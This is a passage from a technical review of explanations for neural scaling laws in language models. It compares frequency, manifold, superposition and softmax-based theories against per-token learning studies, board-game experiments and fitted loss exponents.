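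All four texts should have similar token frequencies, since even the bigram version reproduces them, apart from the very rare pairs that Barkeshli and colleagues removed. The parameter exponent must therefore change mostly because of something else, such as how tokens depend on each other. This is good evidence that single-token frequencies alone don't set the exponent.

All four texts contain power-law data, so they are not evidence that a scaling law can arise without it. The bigram text gave the cleanest power laws in the study. An exponential fit to its results had about 56 times the error of a power-law fit for parameters and 390 times for data. Making some steps on the random graphs more likely than others also improved the fits. Uneven frequencies may therefore make a power law clearer even if they aren't required for one.

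The training method also affects the exponent. On the same web pages, a more conventional way of setting the initial weights and learning rates gave a parameter exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50, although the context length and batch size also differed.

### Dividing up a smooth surface

The random-walk experiment shows a power law without identifying its cause. In Jared Kaplan's older theory, which Amodei mentioned as a rival to his own, the cause is the dimension of the data, and the data need not follow a power law. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the exponent in four steps.

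1. A network converts each input into a list of internal activations. Suppose that the activations that matter for the task lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, called the data manifold.
2. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N regions, each with a width s proportional to N^(-1/d).
3. Within each region, the network approximates the right answer by a linear function. A smooth function departs from its linear approximation by an amount proportional to s².
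4. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as s⁴, which is N^(-4/d).

If d is 8, for example, α_N is 0.5. Halving the width of every region takes 256 (2⁸) times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth of its previous value.

The data could be spread evenly over the surface, with no common or rare items, and the loss would still follow a power law. The exponent still depends on the data, through the surface's number of dimensions. This account is also closer to the spectrum view than it looks, because a smooth kernel on such a surface has a power-law spectrum.

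To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activations, and it was almost exactly 4/α_N. They also built a target by adding two functions of three inputs each. Because a network can learn the two functions separately, the theory predicts the exponent for three dimensions rather than six, and the experiment confirmed this. Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also agreed with the theory. This is good evidence for the mechanism when the target is a smooth function of a few variables.

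The evidence for language is much weaker. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions in the smallest version of GPT-2, whereas the exponent in use at the time, 0.076, implied 53. They did not count this as a contradiction, because a target with simple structure can be easier to learn than the theory assumes. This makes 4/d a lower limit on the exponent. But the newer exponent of about 0.35 implies only 11 dimensions, and with 90 dimensions the lower limit is 0.044, which rules out almost nothing. They also measured only about 7 dimensions within a single passage of text, so a single dimension count may not describe language at all.

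Barkeshli and colleagues point out that their random walks consist of discrete tokens, with no obvious smooth surface. The manifold argument therefore doesn't explain their results either.

### More features than dimensions

A different geometrical limit comes from a network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of only a few thousand. If every token needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, most tokens would have no representation. Networks represent more tokens by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition.

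Liu, Liu and Gore studied this in a toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Each input is a list of up to 10,240 features, only a few of which are active. The network compresses the list into m numbers and is trained to recover the original from them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing how training treated the size of the weights.

With little overlap, the network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the frequency view. It falls as a power law, m^-α, if the frequencies follow a power law, and not otherwise.

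With strong overlap, every feature gets a direction, and the errors come from interference: when one feature is active, every other feature whose direction overlaps with it also registers slightly. If the directions are random in a network of width m, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m, because the squares of a unit vector's m components add up to 1. The loss therefore falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In the experiments, the loss was close to this law whether feature frequencies fell with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

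Here geometry produces the power law and also sets its exponent, at least while the frequencies are not too uneven. When the tail exponent α was above about 0.5, the measured exponent rose from 1 to about 2α. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly perpendicular, and that the features beyond that rank have a total frequency proportional to m^-2α. But if the loss is the sum of a term that falls as 1/m and another that falls as m^-2α, the slower term should dominate as m grows, whereas the experiments show the faster exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training prioritizes the most frequent features when frequencies are very uneven, but they can't predict the value of α at which the change occurs.

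Data also affect the size of the loss. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the loss in a related model falls as feature frequencies become more uneven, because the network adapts its representation to those frequencies.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of real language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The match between the two exponents is encouraging, particularly because token frequencies have α near 0, where the simplest frequency view predicts no power law.

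However, wider language models are usually deeper too, so a fit to width alone can't show that width is responsible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that measurements of the output layer don't show what limits the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would check whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature frequencies change.

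### The claim of universal exponents

In June 2026, Liu and Gore combined superposition with two other mechanisms and argued that the exponents of current language models are fixed. On their account, changing the data or the architecture usually changes only the coefficients, the constants c in

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. They borrow the word "universality" from physics, where very different materials can have the same exponents near a critical point.

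The term for training time comes from the softmax function. A language model gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must make its score much larger than the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that learns to copy such confident predictions in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*.

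1. The network soon learns which scores should be high. After that, it mainly has to increase the overall size of the scores, β.
2. When β is large, most of the remaining loss comes from near ties, where the two highest scores are almost equal. The range of near ties that still cause errors narrows as 1/β, so the loss is proportional to 1/β.
3. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β². This gives β ∝ τ^(1/3).
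4. The loss therefore falls as τ^(-1/3).

This derivation requires only confident targets and enough variety in the data for near ties to occur, with no reference to common or rare items. The exponent was about 1/3 in toy experiments with and without power-law data, and in a small network that classified handwritten digits. The law is temporary, though, because it holds only while β is large but still far below the value it needs to reach. If the targets are not confident, the loss falls faster, much like an exponential.

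Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, fits this prediction well. Liu and Gore let the exponent vary and found values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four of these models. Language models usually see new text at every step, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data. The theory therefore also predicts a data exponent of about 1/3.

It is less clear where in the network this happens. The first study placed the bottleneck in the output layer, even though the output scores in Pythia stopped growing while the loss kept falling. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, then trained a model in a way that bypassed the output softmax, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3. Some scores inside the attention layers, which use softmax to decide how much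 weight to give each earlier token, kept growing at about the predicted rate. This is stronger evidence than the loss exponent alone because it matches a separate prediction about the network's internals.

This view has less support for the depth term. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that most layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out and the loss falls as 1/ℓ. It acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that this proposal does not explain why the layers are similar. It also cites an earlier theory, for a simplified form of attention, in which scaling with depth does depend on a power-law spectrum in the data.

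A large transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For the best shape, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), which gives α_N = 1/3. If training divides computation optimally between parameters and data, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces that loss to 68% of its previous value.

Liu and Gore report good fits to Pythia, to the reconstructed runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, and to a third family called Farseer. But in their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and estimated only the coefficients. For Pythia, they estimated the width term, the depth term and the floor from just six models, and they acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive than that on training time. The effects of width and depth can't be separated using Farseer, because the two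 grow in exact proportion across its models.

Liu and Gore argue from their theory that the number of training steps limits pre-training more than the amount of unique text does, so reusing a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss. On the frequency view, however, more training can't teach a network a rare fact that its dataset doesn't contain.

### Exponents still move with the data

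Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments support the claim that power laws don't require power-law data, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the exponents are fixed. The data exponent on the random graphs ranged from 0.68 to 1.36 rather than being 1/3. The first softmax study notes that such experiments can't explain the small exponent for training time in language models.

The results on simplified English are hard to reconcile with the width law in particular. Those networks all had two layers and differed only in width. In the narrower ones, most parameters were in the table of token vectors, which grows in proportion to width, while the parameters in the layers grow as the square of the width. Given both growth rates, a loss that falls as 1/m should give a parameter exponent between about 0.6 and 0.95 over the widths tested. The bigram text gave 0.98, close to this range,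 but the original web pages gave 0.50. The calculation is rough, but the same kind of network had different exponents on different texts.

Liu and Gore can reply that their law describes large, well-trained transformers learning confident predictions. A network can't confidently predict the next step of a walker with 13 equally likely options, and two-layer networks may be too small. Liu and Gore also accept that the exponents depend on the data early in training. This defence is reasonable, but it means the data still help determine which scaling law applies, through how predictable the next token is rather than how frequencies fall with rank.

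## Do real models learn common things first, in steps?

Three of the four views make different predictions about single tokens. In the simplest version of the frequency view, the loss on a token stays flat until the model learns the one thing the token depends on, and then the loss drops. It drops first on tokens that depend on common things. On the spectrum view, the loss should fall more gradually, as the model picks up weaker and weaker patterns. On the context view, the loss should fall on tokens that depend only on the last few words before it falls on tokens that depend on more distant words. To check these predictions, researchers measure the loss on each token in models of different sizes, or in copies of one model saved during training (checkpoints).

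### Single tokens in the Pythia models

In an early test in 2023, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, though on some it fell sharply between one size and the next. The losses didn't separate into solved and unsolved groups. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

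Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. Calling most tokens polygenic reconciles the model with smooth curves, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. There was only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could also have been noise.

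### Clusters of similar gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta and count them.

1. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the change in each weight that would improve the prediction fastest.
2. They compared the gradients of every pair of tokens. Similar gradients suggest that the model uses the same internal machinery for both predictions.
3. They grouped tokens with similar gradients into clusters and took the size of a cluster as an estimate of how often the model uses that skill.

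The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the 19-million-parameter model and to 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence. When they ranked the clusters by size, the sizes fell with a slope of about -1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The quantization model predicted -1.08, based on Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two slopes compatible.

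The measurement is too imprecise to be much of a test. A slope of -1.24 ± 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so ten times the parameters could leave anywhere from 91% to 36% of the excess loss. On parity data with a known slope of -1.4, the method returned about -1.1, an error larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.2. The choice of tokens is also a problem, because a skill the smallest model has already mastered is unlikely to be among the rarest.

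### Frequent words, then short phrases

The order of learning is easier to measure. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) fitted S-shaped curves to the loss on individual words during training. It found that models of several designs first move towards predicting each word by its overall frequency, regardless of context.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and followed its loss on a million tokens. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Around that point, the models' predictions were closest to plain token frequencies, and then to predictions based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. The models also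 learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in three kinds of network, using over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behaviour on individual words: the word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

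Part of the link between frequency and learning time comes from the earliest stage of training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats on each. After it learns the token frequencies, its loss is 3.0 nats on a token that makes up 5% of text, but 13.8 nats on a token that occurs once in a million, which is worse than before training. Common tokens therefore improve early even if the model has learned nothing about when they occur. This isn't enough to support the frequency view, which requires models to learn common regularities before rare ones. A token's frequency is only a rough guide to the frequency of the regularities that help predict it.

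The curves for individual tokens were much less smooth than the average. Chang and colleagues saw sudden drops and sudden rises, often at similar points in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. This is good evidence that many of the jumps are not noise. The rises conflict with the simplest frequency view, in which a network never loses what it has learned.

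### Learning times in large training runs

In the largest study of single tokens so far, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues carried out more than 110 training runs at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They used a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and varied training steps, data and model size separately.

| What varied | Models | Range |
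|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

They fitted the loss on each test token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss = b + Δ·(1 - σ(λ(a - τ)))

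Here a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the model size, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss starts near b + Δ and ends near b, so Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop, and λ is its sharpness.

They then rebuilt the overall loss curve from these fits.

1. The slope of each fitted curve is a pulse centred on the token's learning time, since the loss on that token changes little before or after its drop.
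2. Lining up all the pulses at their centres and averaging them gives one standard pulse.
3. Counting how many tokens have their learning time at each point gives the spectrum of learning times.
4. Placing a copy of the standard pulse at every learning time and adding the copies up gives a predicted rate of fall for the average loss.

The prediction closely matched the measured rate for steps, data and model size. In all three cases the spectrum was heavy-tailed and roughly a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The standard pulse had nearly the same shape for web pages, mathematics, code and other kinds of text. In further runs with a 19-million-parameter model, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate, depending on the text and the tokenizer.

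### How much the reconstruction explains

Wang and colleagues conclude that the power law in the loss comes mainly from the distribution of learning times. In one sense this has to be true, because the loss is an average over tokens. If the loss on each of 50 tokens out of 1,000 drops by 0.8 nats during a stretch of training, and the rest stay the same, the average loss falls by 0.04 nats.

If the loss above its floor falls as T^-c, where T is the number of training steps, its rate of fall is proportional to T^-(1+c). If each token's loss drops quickly and by a similar amount, the number of tokens with learning times near T must also fall as T^-(1+c). The power law in learning times then follows from the power law in the loss. Wang and colleagues read the learning times from the same curves that they reconstruct, so their result describes how the loss falls but doesn't explain why the learning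 times have this distribution. A stronger test would predict each token's learning time in advance, for example from its frequency, and then build the loss curve from those predictions.

Their suggested reason for the distribution is much like the earlier argument from kinds and subkinds, with rarity in place of variance. It also comes close to assuming the power law.

Wang and colleagues found drops of similar width early and late in training. This shared pulse is more informative, because late drops could have looked different from early ones, and it fits poorly with the simplest models of the frequency view. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, a skill a tenth as common follows the same learning curve ten times more slowly, so its drop should be ten times as wide.

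The training method may explain this. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, and language models usually train with other optimisers. The paper also considers a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. The loss would then fall as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent α instead of α/(1+α). When α is 0.5, the exponent would be 0.5 instead of 0.33. Such a process should produce drops of equal width, although the paper does not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

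The evidence that each token improves in a single step is weaker than the evidence about timing. A sigmoid has only one step, so fitting a sigmoid to a token's curve gives one step even if the curve has three. Wang and colleagues use the fit to locate the largest drop and don't claim that real curves are exactly sigmoids. But they didn't report how often two steps or a gradual decline would fit better, and errors in individual fits can cancel out in the average. Their results therefore don't contradict the 2023 finding that most tokens improve at several scales.

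*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding several steps in the loss of a single token. Training moves a network's weights in many directions at once. The method estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from movement in each chosen direction, then groups tokens whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction. On three-digit addition, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit of the answer the model was learning, while the new method also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. This makes it more plausible that a smooth loss curve for one token can hide several sudden changes, though it doesn't show that all smooth curves do.

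### Which tokens come late

Wang and colleagues compared learning times with three properties of the tokens. On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones across the whole range of frequencies, as the frequency view predicts.

The model also learned tokens later the more context they needed, measured as the shortest context that gave 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. This trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. The context view predicts this order too.

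The third property was the kind of text. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code.

These properties probably overlap. For example, a variable name in a program may be rare and also depend on a definition many lines earlier. Wang and colleagues examined each property separately, so their results can't show whether frequency would still matter among tokens that need the same amount of context. Chang and colleagues did take the token itself into account, and found that tokens were learned only slightly faster in shorter and more common contexts. However, they measured how much text came before the token, not how much of that text was needed to predict it.

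### Arithmetic with equally common difficulties

Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a task whose difficulty they could control. The model had to work out expressions involving addition, subtraction and multiplication, and give the remainder after dividing the result by 23. The expressions had ten possible lengths, and longer ones were harder.

When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line and showed no clear power law. This is evidence that a transformer can learn easy things before hard ones without producing a power law. It doesn't show that power-law data are necessary, since Barkeshli and colleagues found roughly power-law curves without such data.

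The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, even though every length was equally common. Difficulty can therefore set the order of learning even when all categories are equally common. But frequency could still explain the order, because there are far fewer short expressions than long ones, so each short expression comes up more often.

In a second version, the share of each length L was proportional to 1/L², so the shortest expressions made up about 65% of the examples and the longest less than 1%. The decomposition into pulses and learning times worked again. But Wang and colleagues did not report that the loss had become a power law, which would have completed the test.

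The order of learning was much the same in both versions, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 5,955 test examples with measurable learning times in both. That suggests difficulty mattered more than frequency here. But the common expressions in the second version were also the easy ones, so frequency and difficulty would produce the same order. Making the long expressions common would have been a better test.

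### Changing what a model sees next

If learning times are real properties of the training data, they should help in choosing what to train on. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens. They then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They restarted training from step 2,000, giving more weight to the highest-ranked samples and less to the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

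Another experiment kept adjusting the mixture during training to favour the samples with the largest predicted improvement, which gave a speedup of about 1.12 times. The predictions came from a power law fitted to each sample's loss, so a smooth curve was good enough for this purpose once the loss was averaged over the tokens in a sample.

The experiments on real text compared the new mixtures only with the original one, so the gain might come partly from favouring better text in general rather than from matching the text to the model's stage of learning.

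In a more careful test on the arithmetic task, the researchers moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from examples the model had already learned to examples it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on the stage of training. The loss on individual examples dropped earlier, but the drops were no larger. Adding examples from much later in the learning order helped little. In a related test, the researchers replaced the answers to examples the model hadn't learned by the end of the original run with random wrong ones. These examples made up 5% of the training set, yet the loss over the next 10,000 steps barely changed.

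This is better evidence for the frequency view than the correlations are, because it shows that making an item more common can cause a model to learn it sooner. But the effect depends on whether the model is ready to learn the item.

### Difficulty and prerequisites

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) include this readiness in a theory of quanta. They derive that the time a network needs to learn a quantum is roughly proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. For example, computing x⁸ is much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers. A network will still learn a quantum before one that is twice as common if the rarer quantum is four times easier at that point.

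They tested this on parity tasks. With 64 tasks of equal difficulty, networks generally learned the more frequent ones first (the rank correlation was -0.80), and the average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. They also built tasks that each combined two parities. On one of these, the loss fell partway when the network learned one parity, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the other. Polygenic tokens should have similar loss curves.

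Frequency could also reverse the order of learning. Networks learned the components first when compound tasks were only slightly more common than their components, but learned most of the compound tasks first when these were five times as common. The theory is a plausible improvement on ranking by frequency alone, though Minniti and colleagues have not tested it on natural language, where κ would be hard to measure.

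Some evidence suggests that real language models learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The agreement was much weaker when they measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score.

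Models usually learned tasks made by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", no earlier than the simpler tasks themselves (54 of 76 cases). This is partly because the study used a fixed threshold. A model that forms "-ing" words correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 90% of the time would do both about 77% of the time if the errors were independent. It would pass an 80% threshold on each part but not on the combination. The study didn't measure how common each skill is in the training text, so the shared order could come from frequency, difficulty or both.

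### Board games, where the common positions are hard

Rare things in text also tend to be hard, so it is difficult to separate frequency from difficulty, but in some board games the common positions are the hard ones. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros studied AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. It searches possible future moves, guided by a neural network that estimates which player will win from each position.

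In Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to get five marbles in a row, the frequencies of board positions roughly followed Zipf's law, with exponents between 0.8 and 1.0. This is mainly because the games branch, much like the random typist's text. If there are always seven possible moves and players choose at random, each further move gives seven times as many positions, each a seventh as common.

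The networks' estimates were most accurate for the most frequent Connect Four positions and got worse as positions became rarer. Larger networks were more accurate overall. Frequent positions come early in the game, when many continuations are possible, so the networks did best on the positions that are hardest to evaluate. A conventional solver took far longer on these than on the rare positions near the end.

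This is some of the best evidence that frequency itself matters, though a position that takes a solver a long time isn't necessarily hard for a network. But it doesn't support learning in steps. If a network had learned every position up to some rank and none beyond it, the error would have jumped at that rank, but it rose smoothly. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions are not independent quanta.

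The exponents are also a problem for the simplest frequency view. A rank exponent of 0.8 to 1.0 means a tail exponent α between -0.2 and 0, where the quantization model predicts no power law. Yet AlphaZero's playing strength in these games grows as a power of network size. The theory is about loss, not playing strength, so it doesn't apply directly.

Neumann and Gros also changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves in Connect Four, which changed the frequencies of the positions they met. The exponent for playing strength changed too, even over a range of settings where the programs were just as likely to choose an optimal move. The relationship was not the linear one that the quantization model predicts. At the least random settings, between 75% and 90% of the positions came from a few games that the programs played repeatedly, which makes the tail exponent hard to interpret.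 The experiment also changed only the positions that the programs met after training, while their training data stayed the same.

### When larger networks play worse

In checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Two opposing kings, for example, can be placed on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Some endgame positions are therefore among the most common, although they matter little because a simple search can usually find the right move. In Oware, late positions make up none of the 100 or so most common positions, but their share rises to more than 80% further down the ranking.

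Larger Oware networks were more accurate on these late positions and less accurate on the early ones, which matter most for winning. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and then got worse. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the correct estimates for early positions keep changing as the players improve, while those for late positions stay nearly the same, so a large network may forget what it learned about early positions and retain what it learned about late ones. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers.

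The quantization model can't explain this result, because in it a larger network learns everything a smaller one does and more. This problem may not apply to language models trained on a fixed collection of text, since the correct next token in a training document never changes. However, Chang and colleagues found that language models also forget how to predict some tokens during training, and forget rare tokens more often than common ones.

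## Do the predicted exponents match the measured ones?

The order in which models learn tokens is only indirect evidence about scaling laws. A more direct test is to calculate the loss exponent that a power law in the data implies and compare it with the exponent measured in trained networks. For word frequencies, this comparison can't be made with Zipf's original law, because that law doesn't imply an exponent for the loss.

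### The exponent-of-one problem

Suppose a vocabulary has V words with frequencies proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n, so the n most common words make up about ln n/ln V of the text. A model that has learned only those words still lacks

unlearned share ≈ 1 - ln n/ln V

This declines with the logarithm of n, not as a power of n. The exact sums for 50,000 words are as follows.

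| Words learned | Share of text still unlearned | Slope on logarithmic axes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | |
| 100 | 54% | -0.13 |
| 1,000 | 34% | -0.20 |
| 10,000 | 14% | -0.39 |

A power law would have the same slope in every row, but this curve gets steeper until the vocabulary runs out. The measured loss of language models instead flattens as it approaches its floor. Over a short range, the curve's slope could still be near 0.35, so a match with a measured exponent could be accidental.

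Accounting for the larger gain from correctly predicting a rare word doesn't produce a power law either. If the gain is the negative logarithm of the word's frequency, the unlearned part of the loss is roughly 1 - (ln n/ln V)².

Kunstner and Bach proved that training time has the same problem. They also point out that earlier theories of scaling usually assume the exponent on rank is greater than 1, so that a few of the largest components account for most of the loss. That assumption excludes Zipf's original law, in which the exponent is 1.

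Word frequencies in real English fall more steeply beyond about rank 8,000, where Gerlach and Altmann's fit gives α = 0.77. In the quantization model, this would give a parameter exponent of 0.77 and a data exponent of 0.44, compared with about 0.35 and 0.37 in the corrected fit to Hoffmann's runs. The predicted parameter exponent is more than twice the measured one, and the words in this steeper range make up only about a tenth of the text. Using phrases instead of words doesn't solve the problem, because the exponent relating a phrase's frequency to its rank is typically 1 or less.

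The frequency view therefore needs items other than words, with α around 0.35. Without a list of such items, theorists have to infer α from the loss curves it is supposed to explain, which is circular unless the same α also predicts a second number.

### A relation between the two exponents

Whatever the items are, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of α_N/(1+α_N), where α_N is the parameter exponent. The predicted values in the table below come from applying this formula to each study's parameter exponent.

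| Training runs | Measured α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| The same runs, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Farseer, fitted by Videau and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
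| Two layers, standard set-up (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Two layers, alternative set-up (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.501 | 0.334 | 0.408 |
| Four layers, alternative set-up (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.362 |

The measured data exponent is higher than the prediction in every row, though some of the gaps are small. In the last row, the data exponent varied by about 0.09 between model sizes, so the gap of 0.026 is weak evidence of a mismatch. The gap of 0.25 for the two-layer models with the standard set-up is much too large to explain this way.

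Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent in their refit of the Hoffmann runs. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.108 between the predicted and fitted values is nearly five standard errors. With ten times the data, 55% of the data-limited loss should remain according to the prediction, but only 43% according to the fit.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared the quantization model's relation with published exponents and found the results too messy to support or contradict it. They noted that the Hoffmann exponents were slightly closer to this relation than to equality, which the fixed-feature version of the spectrum view predicts. The refit reversed this by raising the data exponent close to the parameter exponent and well above the quantization model's prediction. The original fit had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged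 the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them.

The data and parameter exponents aren't generally equal either. The data exponent is clearly higher in the two-layer models with the standard set-up, and lower in both fits by Videau and colleagues.

### What could explain the gap

One possible explanation is that language models usually see each piece of text only once, so runs with more data also have more training steps. The measured data exponent therefore reflects both the amount of data and the length of training. In the basic quantization model this makes no difference, because data and training steps have the same exponent. But in the "domino" model of steady, one-by-one learning, the exponent for training steps is α, so the prediction for the refitted Hoffmann runs would be 0.348, close to the measured 0.366.

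The artificial parity task also suggests that training speed partly explains the mismatch. The task's data satisfy the frequency view's assumptions, yet its measured exponent for training steps was about one and a half times the prediction. The refitted Hoffmann data exponent is 1.4 times the prediction. A gap of this size is therefore better evidence against the assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency than against the whole view.

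However, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training in a single pass may make the data exponent smaller. A network trained on the same text several times might learn more from each token, which would raise the data exponent and move it further from the prediction.

Another explanation is that networks use extra parameters inefficiently. Zou and colleagues express this by writing the parameter exponent as α_N = γα. For the refitted Hoffmann runs, a data exponent of 0.366 implies α = 0.58, and a parameter exponent of 0.348 then implies γ = 0.60. A network with ten times the parameters would hold only about four times as many items, perhaps because rare items take more capacity. This is plausible, but if γ can be adjusted freely, the theory no longer predicts a relation between the two exponents. The two-layer models with the standard set-up would need α = 1.04 and γ = 0.34, although they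 were trained on similar English text.

The exponent also depends on the training method. Barkeshli and colleagues got different exponents on the same web pages from two set-ups with different initial weights, learning rates, context length and batch size, so the tail of the data's item distribution can't explain the difference.

There may not be a single data exponent to explain. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Hoffmann data, most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average was 0.41 after they removed two extreme values. These curves fitted much better than the usual formula, which is expected because they have many more adjustable numbers.

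### The formula affects the exponents

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds one term for parameters and another for data. Videau and colleagues found that this goes wrong when a model is very large for its dataset, or very small for it. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A·N^-a + B·D^-b)^k

When data are unlimited, the loss above the floor falls as N^-ka, so the parameter exponent is ka. Likewise, the data exponent is kb. On their own runs, k was about 0.31, which gives exponents of about 0.23 for parameters and 0.20 for data, instead of 0.34 and 0.31. From a parameter exponent of 0.23, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.18, which is close to 0.20. On Farseer, the new formula gives 0.13 for parameters and 0.16 for data, and the quantization model predicts 0.12 for data. Whether the same measurements agree with the predicted relation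 therefore depends on the formula used.

The new formula deserves some trust because it predicted held-out runs better than the old one. In Videau and colleagues' own set of runs, the average error for the largest models with the most data fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

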